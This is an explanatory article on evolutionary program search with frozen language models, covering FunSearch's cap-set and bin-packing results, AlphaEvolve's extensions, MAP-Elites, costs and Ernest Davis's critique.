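# Evolutionary program search with frozen language models, from FunSearch to AlphaEvolve

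## What is program search with a frozen language model?

Program search with a frozen language model is a way of improving a computer program by trial and error. A language model, an AI system that writes text and code, proposes a change to an existing program. Other software runs the changed program and scores it. Programs that score well go into the model's next prompt for it to build on, and the cycle repeats thousands or millions of times. The model is called "frozen" because nobody trains it during the search.

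Two systems from Google DeepMind made the method well known. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) introduced FunSearch and reported new results on an old problem in combinatorics. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) described a system of the same name, which works on whole files of code and has sped up the training of Google's language models.

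### The loop and its vocabulary

The evaluator is the code that runs a candidate program and returns one or more scores. The user normally writes it. The programs scored so far form a population, which the program database stores. Selection means choosing which programs, called parents, to work from next. The choice is usually random, with better odds for higher scores. A mutation is a change to one parent. If the prompt contains several parents and the model combines their ideas, this is called crossover, as *EvoMaestro* (Liang, He and colleagues, 2026) explains. Many systems also divide the population into islands, sub-populations that evolve separately, so that one early success does not crowd out every other approach.

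Lin, Nian and Fang (2026), in *Component-Aware Feedback for Self-Evolving Programs*, reduce the whole procedure to a short loop. The user supplies a seed program and a scoring function F. The system then repeats five steps until it has spent its search budget, here a fixed number of rounds:

1. Sample parents: draw a program p from the database, plus a few others for inspiration.
2. Build a prompt from their code and scores.
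3. Generate a change: the language model writes a child program p′.
4. Score it: run the child and compute F(p′).
5. Store it: add the child and its score to the database.

The goal is a program for which F is as high as possible. Nothing in the loop requires the model to be right often.

### Three rounds by hand

Suppose items arrive one at a time at a packing station, and each must go into a box that holds 10 kg before the next item is known. The program to improve is the rule that picks a box for each item. The rule opens a new box only when it finds no suitable one. The evaluator runs each rule on two invented deliveries, with item weights of 6, 5, 3, 4, 2 kg and 7, 5, 3, 5 kg, and counts the boxes used, where fewer is better.

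The seed rule is deliberately stupid: every item gets its own box. That takes nine boxes.

In round one the prompt contains the seed rule, and the model proposes using the first box with enough room. The total drops to five.

In round two the new rule is the parent, and the model writes two children. One puts everything into the first box without checking for room. It would score very well because it needs only two boxes, but each would hold 20 kg, more than a box can hold, so the evaluator rejects the rule. The other child uses whichever box has the most room left. It also needs five boxes, but it does better on the first delivery and worse on the second.

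In round three the prompt contains both five-box rules. The model combines them into a rule that puts an item in a box it would fill exactly, if there is one, and otherwise in the box with the most room. In the first delivery, the 6 and the 5 each start a new box. The 3 would fill neither, so it goes in the box with the 5, which has more room. The 4 then fills the box with the 6, and the 2 fills the other. The second delivery also fits into two boxes.

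| Rule | 6, 5, 3, 4, 2 | 7, 5, 3, 5 | Total boxes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own box for every item (seed) | 5 | 4 | 9 | stored |
| First box with room | 3 | 2 | 5 | stored |
| First box, room or not | 1 | 1 | 2 | rejected, boxes overfull |
| Box with most room | 2 | 3 | 5 | stored |
| Exact fit, else most room | 2 | 2 | 4 | stored, best so far |

The goods weigh 40 kg in all, so no rule can use fewer than four boxes. Real problems seldom have such a clear point at which to stop searching. The "most room" idea tied the record in round two, so a database that kept only rules that beat the record would have discarded it before it became useful.

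The toy example is a case of online bin packing, a problem FunSearch also worked on. Romera-Paredes and colleagues report that several of the rules FunSearch found follow a similar strategy of using the fullest box only when the fit is very tight and otherwise leaving more space.

A rule that is perfect on nine items may still fail on the tenth. Lin and colleagues evolved programs that sort search results by relevance, then tested them on queries that the evaluator had not used. Averaged over twelve datasets, ranking quality rose from 0.251 to 0.400 on the queries used in the search and from 0.257 to 0.346 on the held-out queries, so roughly 60% of the gain carried over.

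### Hard to solve, easy to check

The method suits problems that are hard to solve but easy to check. Checking a packing only requires adding up weights, but finding the best one means choosing among combinations whose number grows very quickly as the list gets longer. Many famous problems are like this, including the NP-complete problems of computer science. A computer can check a proposed answer to one of these quickly, but most researchers believe that no fast method of solving them exists.

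Program search suits problems that are hard to solve but whose answers are easy to check. If a problem is easy to solve, an ordinary algorithm will do, and there is no reason to pay for thousands of model calls. If answers are hard to check, the search has no reliable way to choose which programs to keep. Language models also produce plausible nonsense, but this does little harm as long as the evaluator catches it, as it caught the overfull boxes.

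A graded score also helps. Romera-Paredes and colleagues ask for feedback that measures how much better a candidate is, rather than only whether it passes. Their example is a long list of logical conditions that cannot all hold at once, where the score is the number of conditions satisfied. They put theorem proving outside FunSearch's scope because it lacks such a signal. Laboratory science is hard to score automatically because someone has to do the experiment. Novikov and colleagues call the need for an automated evaluator AlphaEvolve's main limitation.

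An evaluator also constrains programs only on what it measures. When Lin and colleagues scored their search programs on ranking quality alone, their method found programs that produced better rankings than those from the system they had built on. But its programs used 71,800 tokens (the chunks of text that a language model reads and writes) per query, against 53,700, because extra model calls did not lower the score. Once the score included token use, both systems found programs that used six to seven times fewer tokens, with some loss of quality.

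### Why search for a program and not for the answer

The toy search looked for a rule that produces packings rather than for a single packing, so its result also applies to tomorrow's delivery. The advantage of searching for a rule is less obvious in mathematics, where one often wants a single object, called a construction, such as a large set of points or a network with some special property. In that case, one could search for the object directly.

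*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025), which reports on trying AlphaEvolve on 67 problems, gives an example of why searching through programs can help. The problem is to draw as many lines as possible between 50 points without creating a triangle or a closed loop of four lines. The standard approach starts from a random drawing, adds or removes one line at a time, and keeps any change that improves the score. It gets stuck because many of the 2^1,225 possible drawings are messy ones that no single change improves, even though they are far from the best. The best drawing, the Hoffman–Singleton graph, is highly regular, and a short program can generate it, as can many other programs. The messy drawings may correspond to no simple program at all, so a search that moves from program to program may avoid them.

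Georgiev and colleagues offer this only as a possible explanation and did not measure the effect. The saving in size, however, is clear from one of FunSearch's constructions, which consists of 237,984 vectors of 24 numbers each but is generated by a program only a few lines long. Mathematicians call the length of the shortest program that outputs an object its Kolmogorov complexity. Romera-Paredes and colleagues believe FunSearch could handle such large cases because its search is biased toward objects of low complexity. That bias would help little with an object that has no pattern to exploit.

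Calling a language model takes far more time and compute than adding a line to a drawing, so program search may examine thousands or millions of times fewer candidates than a direct search over constructions. Georgiev and colleagues concede that traditional brute-force methods are hard to beat when scoring takes little compute. They therefore evolve search heuristics, which are programs that look for a good construction instead of writing one out directly. Each heuristic runs for a fixed time, perhaps 100 seconds, and its score is that of the best object it finds. One slow model call can then start a fast search through millions of candidates. The evolved heuristics are often hard to interpret, though mathematicians can still study the objects they find. Georgiev and colleagues also grant that experts using conventional tools could probably have matched some of their improvements.

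### From genetic programming to language models

Evolving programs is an old idea. Koza (1997), in *Genetic Programming*, describes a general problem-solving method in which programs evolve by survival of the fittest, with computer analogues of sexual recombination and mutation. John Koza, a Stanford computer scientist, did much to establish the field around 1990. The classic version stores a program as a tree of operations. Crossover swaps randomly chosen branches between two parents, and mutation replaces a branch with a random new one. Population, selection and scoring work much as they do in the newer systems, but the changes come from a different source. In genetic programming, people designed the mutation operators by hand and chose which functions and variables evolution could use.

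Random edits are a poor way to change code. A small change to a program can alter its behaviour completely, whereas a small change to a number usually has a small effect. Random edits are even less likely to succeed when a repair requires several changes at once. If a random edit had one chance in a hundred of fixing any given bug, it would have one chance in ten billion of fixing five together.

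*Evolution through Large Models* (Lehman, Jain and colleagues, 2022) used a language model to mutate programs. The model was small, with 300 million parameters, and its training data came from GitHub, where programmers store successive versions of their code with a note on each change. It had learned to predict the change from the old code and the note. To get a mutation, the researchers gave it a program and a note such as "Small change to make_walker function".

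"Evolution through Large Models" tested a language model as a mutation operator on a short function that reports whether the sum of four bits is odd or even. The function contained up to five bugs, four misnamed variables and one wrong number, and a single mutation had to fix them all. The success rate of conventional random mutation fell exponentially with the number of bugs, and it never fixed all five in 100,000 attempts. The language model could fix all five, and its success rate fell noticeably only when the wrong number was added. Programmers correct misnamed variables all the time, so the test favours a model trained on their corrections. The result is good evidence that a model can make several matching changes at once, but much weaker evidence that it can come up with a new algorithm.

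In the main experiment, programs described two-dimensional walking robots made of masses and springs, a domain new to the model. The database was a grid of 1,728 cells, one for each combination of height, width and mass, and each cell kept the best walker of its type. Starting from one simple hand-written program each, most runs had filled nearly the whole grid after about a million evaluations.

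### What "frozen" rules out

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds to a prompt. A weight update is any training step that changes them, and a frozen model receives none during the search. The child program in round t is a random draw from M(· | c_t, θ), where M is the model, c_t is the prompt for that round, and θ is the weights, which are the same in every round.

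Lehman and colleagues kept their model frozen only for some initial runs. They then trained it further on the changes accepted into the grid, which greatly improved its performance. But they also found that larger general-purpose models, with suitable prompts and no special training, beat their own model at the bug-fixing task. The following year, FunSearch also used a model without special training. The model had already been trained extensively on code, which "frozen" permits, but not on the problems FunSearch was trying to solve.

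Everything around the model can change. The database grows, selection picks different parents, and the prompt in round 500 may contain programs that did not exist in round 1. Lin and colleagues' experiment shows how much the content of the prompts can matter. They kept the same model and changed only the prompts, adding a record of which parts of the program each earlier edit had touched and how every score had changed in response. On ten of the twelve datasets, the search then reached the older system's final score, after a median of 31 rounds instead of 100. On held-out queries, it scored higher than the older system on nine datasets and lower on three, in one case by a quarter.

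Any progress the search makes therefore accumulates outside the model, as scored code. It is not obvious why scores can keep rising when every proposal comes from the same fixed model, or whether repeatedly sampling from one unchanging prompt would do just as well. Another question is whether the programs a frozen model finds make later models better, and by how much. Novikov and colleagues suggest training the next generation of models on what the search achieves, and AlphaEvolve has already made some of Google's training code faster. In 2025 they called these gains moderate and estimated that feeding them back into the next version takes months.

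## How did FunSearch work, and what did it find?

FunSearch worked on only one short function inside a program that people had otherwise finished. Its best-known results concern cap sets, which are also a convenient example of how it worked.

### What is a cap set?

A vector of dimension n is a list of n digits, each 0, 1 or 2, so there are 3^n of them. Adding vectors means adding their digits in each position and keeping only the remainder after dividing by 3, so 2 + 2 = 1. Three different vectors form a line if they add up to zero, which happens exactly when, in every position, their digits are all the same or all different. A cap set is a collection of vectors that contains no line. The card game Set uses the same rule. Its 81 cards correspond to the vectors of dimension four, and a cap set is a layout that contains no valid set.

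In dimension two, the nine vectors form a 3 × 3 grid, and the largest cap set has four points. Suppose a cap set had five. Each row of the grid is a line, so it can hold at most two of the points, and the five would have to split 2, 2 and 1. Let p be the point alone in its row. The other four points must lie on the three other lines through p, so one of these lines contains at least two of them. That line then contains three points of the set, including p, which is not allowed in a cap set.

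The problem quickly gets harder as the dimension increases. In 2023 mathematicians knew the exact maximum only up to dimension six. For dimension eight, Romera-Paredes and colleagues estimated the search space at about 3^1,600.

### The skeleton

The user of FunSearch writes a skeleton, a working program with one function left to improve. For cap sets, this function gives each vector a numerical priority. The rest of the skeleton is a greedy procedure that goes through the vectors from highest to lowest priority and adds each one unless it would complete a line with two vectors already chosen. Ties go to the vector that comes first in numerical order. The evaluator returns the size of the finished set.

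Suppose the priority is the number of nonzero digits. In dimension two, 11, 12, 21 and 22 come first. The procedure adds 11 and then 12 to the set, which rules out 10 because the three would sum to zero. It then adds 21, which rules out 01 and 00. It can still add 22, which rules out 02 and 20. No points are left to add, so the set ends with four, the maximum in dimension two.

Every order leads to four points in dimension two, but the order matters in dimension three. FunSearch's starting function gives every vector a priority of 0, so the procedure collects the eight vectors that contain no 2, one fewer than the maximum of nine. A better function would give the highest priority to the vectors (x, y, z) in which z is the remainder of x² + y² after division by 3. There are nine of these, and no three form a line. In higher dimensions, FunSearch relied on the language model to come up with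 such formulas.

Zhai and colleagues, who later built a similar system, list the sizes FunSearch reached in *X-evolve* (2025). The starting function always gives 2^n.

| Dimension | All vectors | Starting function | FunSearch | Maximum, as known in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| 4 | 81 | 16 | 20 | 20 |
| 5 | 243 | 32 | 45 | 45 |
| 6 | 729 | 64 | 112 | 112 |
| 7 | 2,187 | 128 | 236 | unknown |
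| 8 | 6,561 | 256 | 512 | unknown |

### Prompts, selection and islands

Each prompt contained two earlier priority functions, named priority_v0 and priority_v1, with the lower-scoring one first. The prompt ended with the opening line of priority_v2, with no body. A code model continues the text it receives, so it wrote a third version. The prompt left out the greedy procedure and the evaluator. The model answered each prompt four times, and the evaluator ran each new function with a limit of 30 seconds and 2 GB of memory. FunSearch discarded functions that crashed, exceeded the limits or produced invalid sets.

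The database had ten islands, all of which started from the same function. To build a prompt, FunSearch picked an island at random and then picked functions from it. It grouped functions with identical scores on every test input into clusters, and chose cluster i, with score s_i, with probability

P_i = exp(s_i / T) / Σ_j exp(s_j / T).

T is the temperature, and the lower it is, the more the choice favours high scores. It started at 0.1, fell steadily towards zero as the island collected programs, and was reset to 0.1 after every 30,000 programs. Even at 0.1, a cluster that scores one point higher than another is e^10, or about 22,000, times as likely to be chosen, so the search within an island built almost entirely on the best programs. Inside the chosen cluster, shorter functions were more likely to be chosen.

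Such greedy selection can easily get stuck, and the islands were the main protection against this. Every four hours, FunSearch emptied the five islands whose best programs scored lowest. It restarted each one from the best program of a randomly chosen surviving island, so the search spent more time building on promising programs.

The language model was Codey, a Google model built on PaLM 2 with extra training on code. Romera-Paredes and colleagues chose it over slower models that write better code because each result took around a million samples. Fifteen copies of the model wrote functions while about 150 evaluators tested them on ordinary processors.

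### The cap set results

In dimension eight, FunSearch found a cap set of 512 vectors, beating the previous record of 496. The greedy procedure lists vectors in the order it adds them, and the researchers noticed that the first 128 contained no zeros. They used the evolved code for hints and worked out an explicit description of the whole set as four blocks of 128 vectors. This description resembles the Hill cap, a construction from the 1970s that gives a cap set of 112 vectors in dimension six.

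Mathematicians care more about how fast the largest cap sets grow with dimension. If c_n is the largest size in dimension n, the capacity C is the limit of c_n^(1/n), roughly the factor by which the maximum grows with each extra dimension. Joining each vector of one cap set to each vector of another produces a cap set in the combined dimension. Repeating this with copies of a cap set of size s in dimension n shows that C is at least s^(1/n). The 512-vector cap set in dimension eight therefore gives a lower bound of 512^(1/8), or about 2.181. Yves Edel had already reached 2.2174 in 2004, so the record in dimension eight did not improve the bound on C.

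Edel's method, summarized in *Artifical intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024), combines small cap sets into large ones according to a pattern called an admissible set. FunSearch looked for admissible sets in which every vector has the same number of nonzero digits and no two vectors have them in the same positions. Any three vectors must also have some position where their digits, in any order, are 0, 1, 2; 0, 0, 1; or 0, 0, 2. Larger admissible sets give better lower bounds. *New Lower Bounds for Cap Sets* (Tyrrell, 2022) used a SAT solver, a program that looks for ways to satisfy a list of logical conditions, to raise the bound to 2.2180, the first improvement in nearly two decades.

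FunSearch first evolved a priority function for vectors of 12 digits, 7 of them nonzero. It found a complete admissible set, with one vector for each of the 792 possible choices of positions, which raised the bound to 2.2184. The researchers read the code and saw that it treated the 12 digits as four groups of three. Rotating the digits within any group left the set unchanged. According to Romera-Paredes and colleagues, fewer than 1% of such sets have this symmetry, yet all three runs that found a complete set found a symmetric one.

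The researchers then rewrote the skeleton to consider only symmetric sets. This shrank the search space enough for FunSearch to handle vectors of 24 digits, where it found the set of 237,984 vectors mentioned earlier. That set gives a bound of 2.2202.

The paper correctly calls this the largest improvement in 20 years, but the only other one in that time was Tyrrell's. The best upper bound was 2.756, so FunSearch closed about 0.4% of the gap between the lower and upper bounds.

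The team also compared FunSearch with a SAT solver on five sizes of admissible set, giving the solver 1,024 parallel jobs of at least 50 hours for each size. Without extra help, the solver completed only the smallest, while FunSearch completed four. The solver completed three when given constraints Tyrrell had devised by hand, and FunSearch completed all five using its new symmetry. The team did not report giving the symmetry to the solver, so it is unclear how much of FunSearch's lead at the largest size came from searching through programs.

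### Bin packing

For online bin packing, the evolving function scored each open bin for the next item, and the skeleton put the item in the bin with the highest score. The search started from best fit, the standard rule that puts each item in the fullest bin with enough room. First fit, the other standard rule, is the "first box with room" rule from the packing example. The table gives the number of bins used beyond a theoretical minimum, which even a packer who sees all the items in advance may not reach.

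| Test items | First fit | Best fit | FunSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120, evenly spread sizes | 6.42% | 5.81% | 5.30% |
| 1,000, evenly spread sizes | 5.23% | 4.94% | 2.47% |
| 5,000, Weibull sizes | 4.23% | 3.98% | 0.68% |
| 100,000, Weibull sizes | 4.00% | 3.79% | 0.03% |

In the Weibull distribution, most sizes cluster around a typical value, as they do in many real scheduling problems. The rules worked on much longer lists than the ones FunSearch evolved them on, which had 120 items for the evenly spread sizes and 5,000 for the Weibull sizes.

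The best rule for evenly spread item sizes beats best fit by using the strategy described earlier, which puts an item where it fits tightly or, failing that, where it leaves plenty of room. Bins hold 150 units and no item is smaller than 20, so a gap of 18 or 19 units is useless. The rule gives a bin a score of 4 if the item would leave at most 2 units free. The score drops to 0.9 for a gap of 8 or 9 units, then rises gradually to 0.99 for gaps above 21.

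This comparison somewhat favours FunSearch because it tailored its rules to items from the same distribution as the test, while first fit and best fit are general rules. Romera-Paredes and colleagues note that earlier genetic-programming work had evolved packing rules that matched first fit, and that some rules with a memory of past items had beaten best fit.

### Reliability and cost

The success rate depended heavily on the problem. All ten bin-packing runs on the Weibull data beat both standard rules, and all 15 admissible-set runs beat Tyrrell's bound, but only 4 of 140 runs found the 512-vector cap set.

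Romera-Paredes and colleagues estimate that an admissible-set experiment of two million samples would cost $800 to $1,400 on rented hardware. This assumes running StarCoder, an open model with 15 billion parameters, for two days on 15 graphics processors. The experiment would use 250 to 500 kWh, about 0.5% of the energy used to train StarCoder. If a cap-set run cost about the same, then at one success in 35 runs, finding a 512-vector set would cost roughly $28,000 to $49,000, excluding labor.

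The team tested the parts of the system on the complete symmetric set of 3,003 vectors with 15 digits, running each version five times:

- The full system found the complete set in two runs.
- With one earlier program in the prompt instead of two, it succeeded once.
- With a single island, it found large sets but never the complete one.
- Without the skeleton, or with the starting prompt reused throughout, it never succeeded and did much worse.

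With only five runs, the difference between two successes and one could be chance. The evidence for the skeleton and for updating the prompts is stronger because the differences in average score were large. Later researchers have compared evolution with simpler kinds of search more thoroughly.

Replacing Codey with StarCoder made a modest difference. StarCoder never found the complete set, but its best sets still improved on Tyrrell's bound. Replacing the language model with random edits hurt the results far more. Even after 50 million programs, all of those runs were at least 240 vectors short of the complete set. The team had tuned the random edits by hand so that the edits could reproduce FunSearch's best programs, and kept finding operations they had left out. Still, random edits did better than the researchers expected, which suggests the skeleton and selection method contributed a good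 deal.

The team gave figures for the best run to Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, who published them in *Using a large language model to generate program mutations* (2024). The starting function fell 1,161 vectors short of the complete set. The shortfall was 468 after 840 model calls and 75 after 88,548 calls. The run reached the complete set after 1,732,100 calls, so the last 75 vectors took about 95% of the calls.

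### Davis's critique

Davis argues in a review that the excitement about FunSearch was unwarranted. Part of the argument concerns how much people contributed. The FunSearch team had described the priority function as usually the hardest part to devise. Davis replies that a good new skeleton is much harder, and that this is why the language model was not allowed to change it.

Runs without a skeleton failed, which supports Davis. However, the cap-set skeleton is a very simple greedy procedure. With the starting function it reaches only 256 vectors in dimension eight, and the evolved function raises this to 512. The growth bound supports Davis more strongly. About 0.0018 of the 0.0022 gain came after people had spotted the symmetry and rewritten the skeleton. Davis gives almost all the credit for that step to Jordan Ellenberg, a mathematician on the team, but also considers it the most interesting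 part of the project. That step depended on FunSearch producing code that a person could read.

Davis also objects that nobody told the model what problem it was working on, so even a superhuman mathematician in its place could not have used its abilities. This is largely right about FunSearch, but overstated. The starting function that Romera-Paredes and colleagues print includes a comment about adding a vector "to the cap set", and the prompts contained versions of that function. However, the model could not see how the program used the priorities, and the researchers believe it made little use of context. AlphaEvolve later removed the restriction to a single function.

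Another suggestion was to try richer skeletons, such as ones whose priorities depend on the vectors already chosen. The team had tried this for cap sets without getting better results.

Davis is more persuasive on why the method works. The researchers attribute its success to a bias toward objects that short programs can generate. Davis points out that a brute-force program of about 40 lines would find the true maximum in any dimension but would take impractically long, so shortness alone cannot be the explanation. The evaluator's time limit excludes such programs, so FunSearch looks for code that is both short and fast. Davis also doubts that the language model tends to write short code, but the search does not need it to, because the selection rule already favours shorter functions.

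Davis's prediction about the method's reach has proved the least accurate. Davis saw "essentially zero reason to believe" that FunSearch or any related technique would help with pressing scientific and engineering problems. In 2023, FunSearch had already set records beyond cap sets. In a problem about sending messages without error, it found a set of 754 points, while the previous record was 748. AlphaEvolve has since sped up training code at Google. These successes all had the fast evaluator and graded score that Davis accepted as necessary. Davis also asked which problems the team had tried without success, and the 2023 paper does not list them.

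### Where the cap-set bounds stand now

FunSearch no longer holds the record for the growth bound. *X-evolve* raised the bound to 2.2203 in 2025 with an admissible set of 1,270,863 vectors of 27 digits. Lu (2026), in *A Constructive Lower Bound for the Growth Constant of Ternary Cap Sets*, reports a later bound of 2.22175 by Naslund and proves a new one of 2.2292. Lu's improvement on FunSearch's bound is about four times FunSearch's improvement on Tyrrell's. It came from a new way of combining small sets that allows those sets to contain lines.

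The upper bound has barely improved since Ellenberg and Dion Gijswijt proved it in 2016. Jiang (2021), in *Improved explicit upper bounds for the Cap Set Problem*, lowered the bound on the size of a cap set by a factor of √n, too little to change the growth rate. As of November 2026, the capacity is known to lie between 2.2292 and 2.7552.

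## How does AlphaEvolve extend the loop?

AlphaEvolve keeps FunSearch's basic loop, but Google DeepMind changed each step so the system could work on longer programs and use slower evaluators. Novikov and colleagues illustrate the loop with a program that trains a small neural network to classify images.

### One iteration

The user supplies a complete program and puts special comments around the parts that AlphaEvolve may rewrite. The starting code can be crude as long as it runs. In the image-classifier example, the marked parts include the network definition and the training settings to try. The scoring function is outside the markers, so AlphaEvolve cannot change it.

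AlphaEvolve draws a parent from the program database, along with other programs as inspiration. The parent here is a network of three residual blocks, which are groups of layers that add their output to their input. It classifies 86.2% of images correctly and has an average score of 0.624, which combines accuracy with a measure of the network's confidence in the right answers. The inspiration is a simpler network with 79.6% accuracy and an average score of 0.513.

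The prompt tells the model to act as an expert software developer. It then shows the inspiration program and the parent, each with its scores, followed by the rules for writing an edit and a request for a new idea. It also tells the model to keep its changes consistent with one another. A new layer, for example, has no effect until the code that runs the network uses it.

The model replies with a short explanation and a series of search-and-replace edits. Each edit quotes the exact lines to find and gives the lines that should replace them. In the example, the model proposes a deeper network and a different optimizer, the rule that adjusts the network during training:

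| Part | Parent | Child |
|---|---|---|
| Residual blocks | 3 | 6 |
| Channels in each block | 32, 64, 128 | 32, 32, 64, 64, 128, 128 |
| Optimizer | Adam | AdamW, with a weight decay of 0.0001 |

The model suggests weight decay, which pulls the network's weights toward zero, to prevent overfitting. AlphaEvolve applies the edits, and the evaluator trains the new network and scores it. The published example does not include the child program's score. The database stores the child with its results, and later prompts can include it as a parent or as inspiration.

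Training the classifier changes the classifier's weights, but Gemini, the Google language model that wrote the edit, stays frozen.

### Longer programs and richer prompts

AlphaEvolve can evolve hundreds of lines across several marked parts of a file, in any programming language, whereas FunSearch was limited to one short function. Search-and-replace edits help because the model does not have to repeat unchanged code. For very short programs, or when a complete rewrite makes more sense, the user can ask the model to rewrite the whole block instead.

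Because AlphaEvolve works on a whole file, it can change parts that depend on each other. For matrix multiplication, for instance, it changed a program's optimizer, starting values, loss function and range of settings. According to Google Cloud's *Use AlphaEvolve*, however, Google has tested the commercial version on one code location at a time and has not yet validated evolving several marked blocks together.

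The prompts can also contain much more than FunSearch's did, including written instructions, equations, research papers and the output of earlier programs. This largely answers Davis's objection that FunSearch's prompts didn't say what problem the model was working on. However, the commercial version's prompts leave out the fixed code around the marked part by default, according to Google Cloud's *AlphaEvolve API reference*. They describe the problem but may not show how the rest of the program uses the code being edited. Google recommends including the full program for complex structural changes.

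AlphaEvolve's evaluators can return comments as well as scores. In a Google tutorial, AlphaEvolve searches for a way to fit 26 circles into a square with the largest possible sum of radii. If any circles overlap, the evaluator gives the program a score of minus infinity and returns a description of the error. Later prompts include this description, whereas FunSearch discarded invalid programs.

AlphaEvolve can also vary the prompts themselves. The user can write several versions of a passage and let the system choose among them at random. The language model also writes additional instructions and context for its own later prompts, which Novikov and colleagues call meta-prompt evolution. A separate database stores these instructions, which evolve alongside the programs. Novikov and colleagues do not explain how the system scores these instructions. One natural measure would be the quality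 of the programs the model writes when following them.

### A fast model and a strong one

The original AlphaEvolve used two models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Pro. Flash was faster, so it could generate more ideas in the same time, while Pro occasionally made better suggestions.

Georgiev and colleagues compared a cheap model with an expensive one on a problem in mathematical analysis that takes little time to score. The cheap model needed about twice as many calls, but cost about 15 times less per input token and 30 times less per output token. If the calls were of similar length, it would have cost between a seventh and a fifteenth as much overall. Many runs of the cheap model were the least expensive way to beat the best published bound, and cost a few dollars.

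On a harder problem, the cheap model failed to find the most elaborate constructions. Yet runs that used only expensive models sometimes did worse than runs that also used cheaper ones occasionally. Georgiev and colleagues suggest that weaker models add variety, even though their output is worse on average.

Google Cloud lets users combine up to two models and set each one's share of the calls. The default model has been Gemini 4 Argon since October 26, 2026. When Google changes the default, existing experiments keep their old model.

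### Testing slow programs

Evaluating a program may mean training a neural network, which can take hours. AlphaEvolve therefore supports an evaluation cascade, a series of increasingly difficult tests. A program must do well on each test to reach the next. If a full test takes an hour, a quick test takes a minute, and the quick test eliminates 90% of programs, then testing 1,000 programs would take about 117 hours of computing instead of 1,000. However, the quick test may eliminate a program that would have done well on the full test.

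Novikov and colleagues consider it feasible to spend around 100 compute-hours evaluating a single program, but running that work on one machine can slow down evolution. The changes behind AlphaEvolve's best-known matrix multiplication result required 15 mutations. If each had taken 100 hours to evaluate, evaluating them one after another would have taken about two months. Splitting each evaluation perfectly across 100 machines would have reduced this to 15 hours.

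The system is also asynchronous. Model calls and evaluations run at the same time, and each waits only for the results it needs. If one program takes ten minutes to test and another takes two hours, the search can build on the first while the second is still running.

Running more of the search in parallel saves time but can use more compute. Georgiev and colleagues ran AlphaEvolve with between 2 and 20 parallel threads. With 20, it beat the published bound much sooner but needed more model calls in total. One likely reason is that a prompt can include only finished results, so with more threads the model writes more programs before results from those still running can be added to its prompts.

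### Several scores at once

An evaluator can return several scores, such as a program's accuracy and speed. AlphaEvolve can try to improve all of them, and Novikov and colleagues found that this often helps even when the user cares about only one. They suggest that programs that do well on different measures tend to work differently, so showing them to the model leads to more varied proposals.

The commercial version can choose parents from the Pareto frontier. A program is on the frontier if no other program is at least as good on every score and better on at least one. For example, a classifier that is 90% accurate and takes ten minutes to train can share the frontier with one that is 85% accurate and takes two minutes. A third classifier that is 84% accurate and takes three minutes is not on the frontier, because the second is more accurate and trains faster. Google recommends using three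 to five scores, since programs are harder to compare on more scores.

Some qualities, such as simplicity, are hard to express as a formula. AlphaEvolve can use a separate language model to grade programs on these qualities, then either include the grades among the programs' scores or reject programs whose grades are too low. This makes the evaluator more flexible, but the model's grades can be wrong in ways that direct measurements cannot.

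### MAP-Elites: keep the best of each kind

A database that keeps only the highest scores can fill up with near-copies of one program. Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, describe an algorithm called MAP-Elites that avoids this by keeping the best solution of each kind. The user chooses features that define the kinds, such as a robot's height and weight, and divides each feature into ranges. Together, the ranges form a grid. The basic algorithm fills some cells with random solutions and then repeats four steps:

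1. Pick an occupied cell at random and copy its solution.
2. Mutate the copy.
3. Measure the new solution's score and features, which determine its cell.
4. Store it if the cell is empty or if it beats the current occupant. Otherwise discard it.

Here is an invented grid for image classifiers, with code length and training time as the features. The numbers are accuracy scores, and the arrows show the changes after three new programs arrive.

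| | Trains in under 1 minute | Trains in 1 to 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Under 50 lines | 0.80 | 0.84 → 0.87 |
| 50 lines or more | empty → 0.78 | 0.86 |

The first new program has 60 lines, trains in 30 seconds and scores 0.78. That is the lowest score of all, but the grid keeps the program because its cell was empty. The next has 70 lines, trains in five minutes and scores 0.85. That is the second-best score so far, but the grid discards the program because another of the same kind has scored 0.86. The last has 40 lines, trains in three minutes and scores 0.87, so it replaces the program that scored 0.84.

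The grid keeps two fast programs. A list of the four highest scores would have kept none, because the programs that scored 0.87, 0.86, 0.85 and 0.84 all take more than a minute to train. Either fast program may contain an idea that later improves a slower one. Mouret and Clune argue that the best route to a good solution in one cell may start from a solution in a distant cell.

Choosing cells at random also makes low-scoring programs much more likely to be selected than they were under FunSearch's rule, so many mutations start from weak programs. The results depend on which features the user chooses for the grid. A grid based on code length, for example, puts two programs of equal length in the same cell even if they use entirely different methods.

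Lehman and colleagues' grid kept the best walking robot of each type in the same way. AlphaEvolve's database combines ideas from MAP-Elites with islands, but Novikov and colleagues say little more about how the database works. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), which applies the system to encryption software, gives program length and code complexity as examples of features that can preserve diversity.

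OpenEvolve, an open-source version of AlphaEvolve, combines the two methods by giving each island its own grid, so a program competes only with programs of the same kind on the same island. The islands form a ring, and programs occasionally migrate between them. One sample configuration has five islands and puts three top-scoring programs and two chosen for diversity in each prompt.

Besides the different kinds of programs kept in the grids, the islands preserve different lines of descent. Two islands may have equally long and fast programs that grew out of different ideas. A single grid would keep only the better one, but separate islands can develop both.

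### AlphaEvolve and FunSearch compared

Novikov and colleagues summarize the differences between their system and its predecessor as follows:

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Code that evolves | One function, 10–20 lines | Whole file, up to hundreds of lines |
| Language | Python | Any |
| Evaluation time | Up to 20 minutes on one processor | Hours, in parallel, on AI chips if needed |
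| Model calls | Millions | Thousands |
| Effect of stronger models | No benefit | Better results |
| Prompt | Earlier programs | Earlier programs, background and feedback |
| Scores | One | One or several |

Slow evaluators are practical in AlphaEvolve because it makes fewer model calls than FunSearch. At 100 compute-hours per program, testing 5,000 programs takes 500,000 compute-hours, which is expensive but possible for a large company. Testing a million programs would take 100 million compute-hours.

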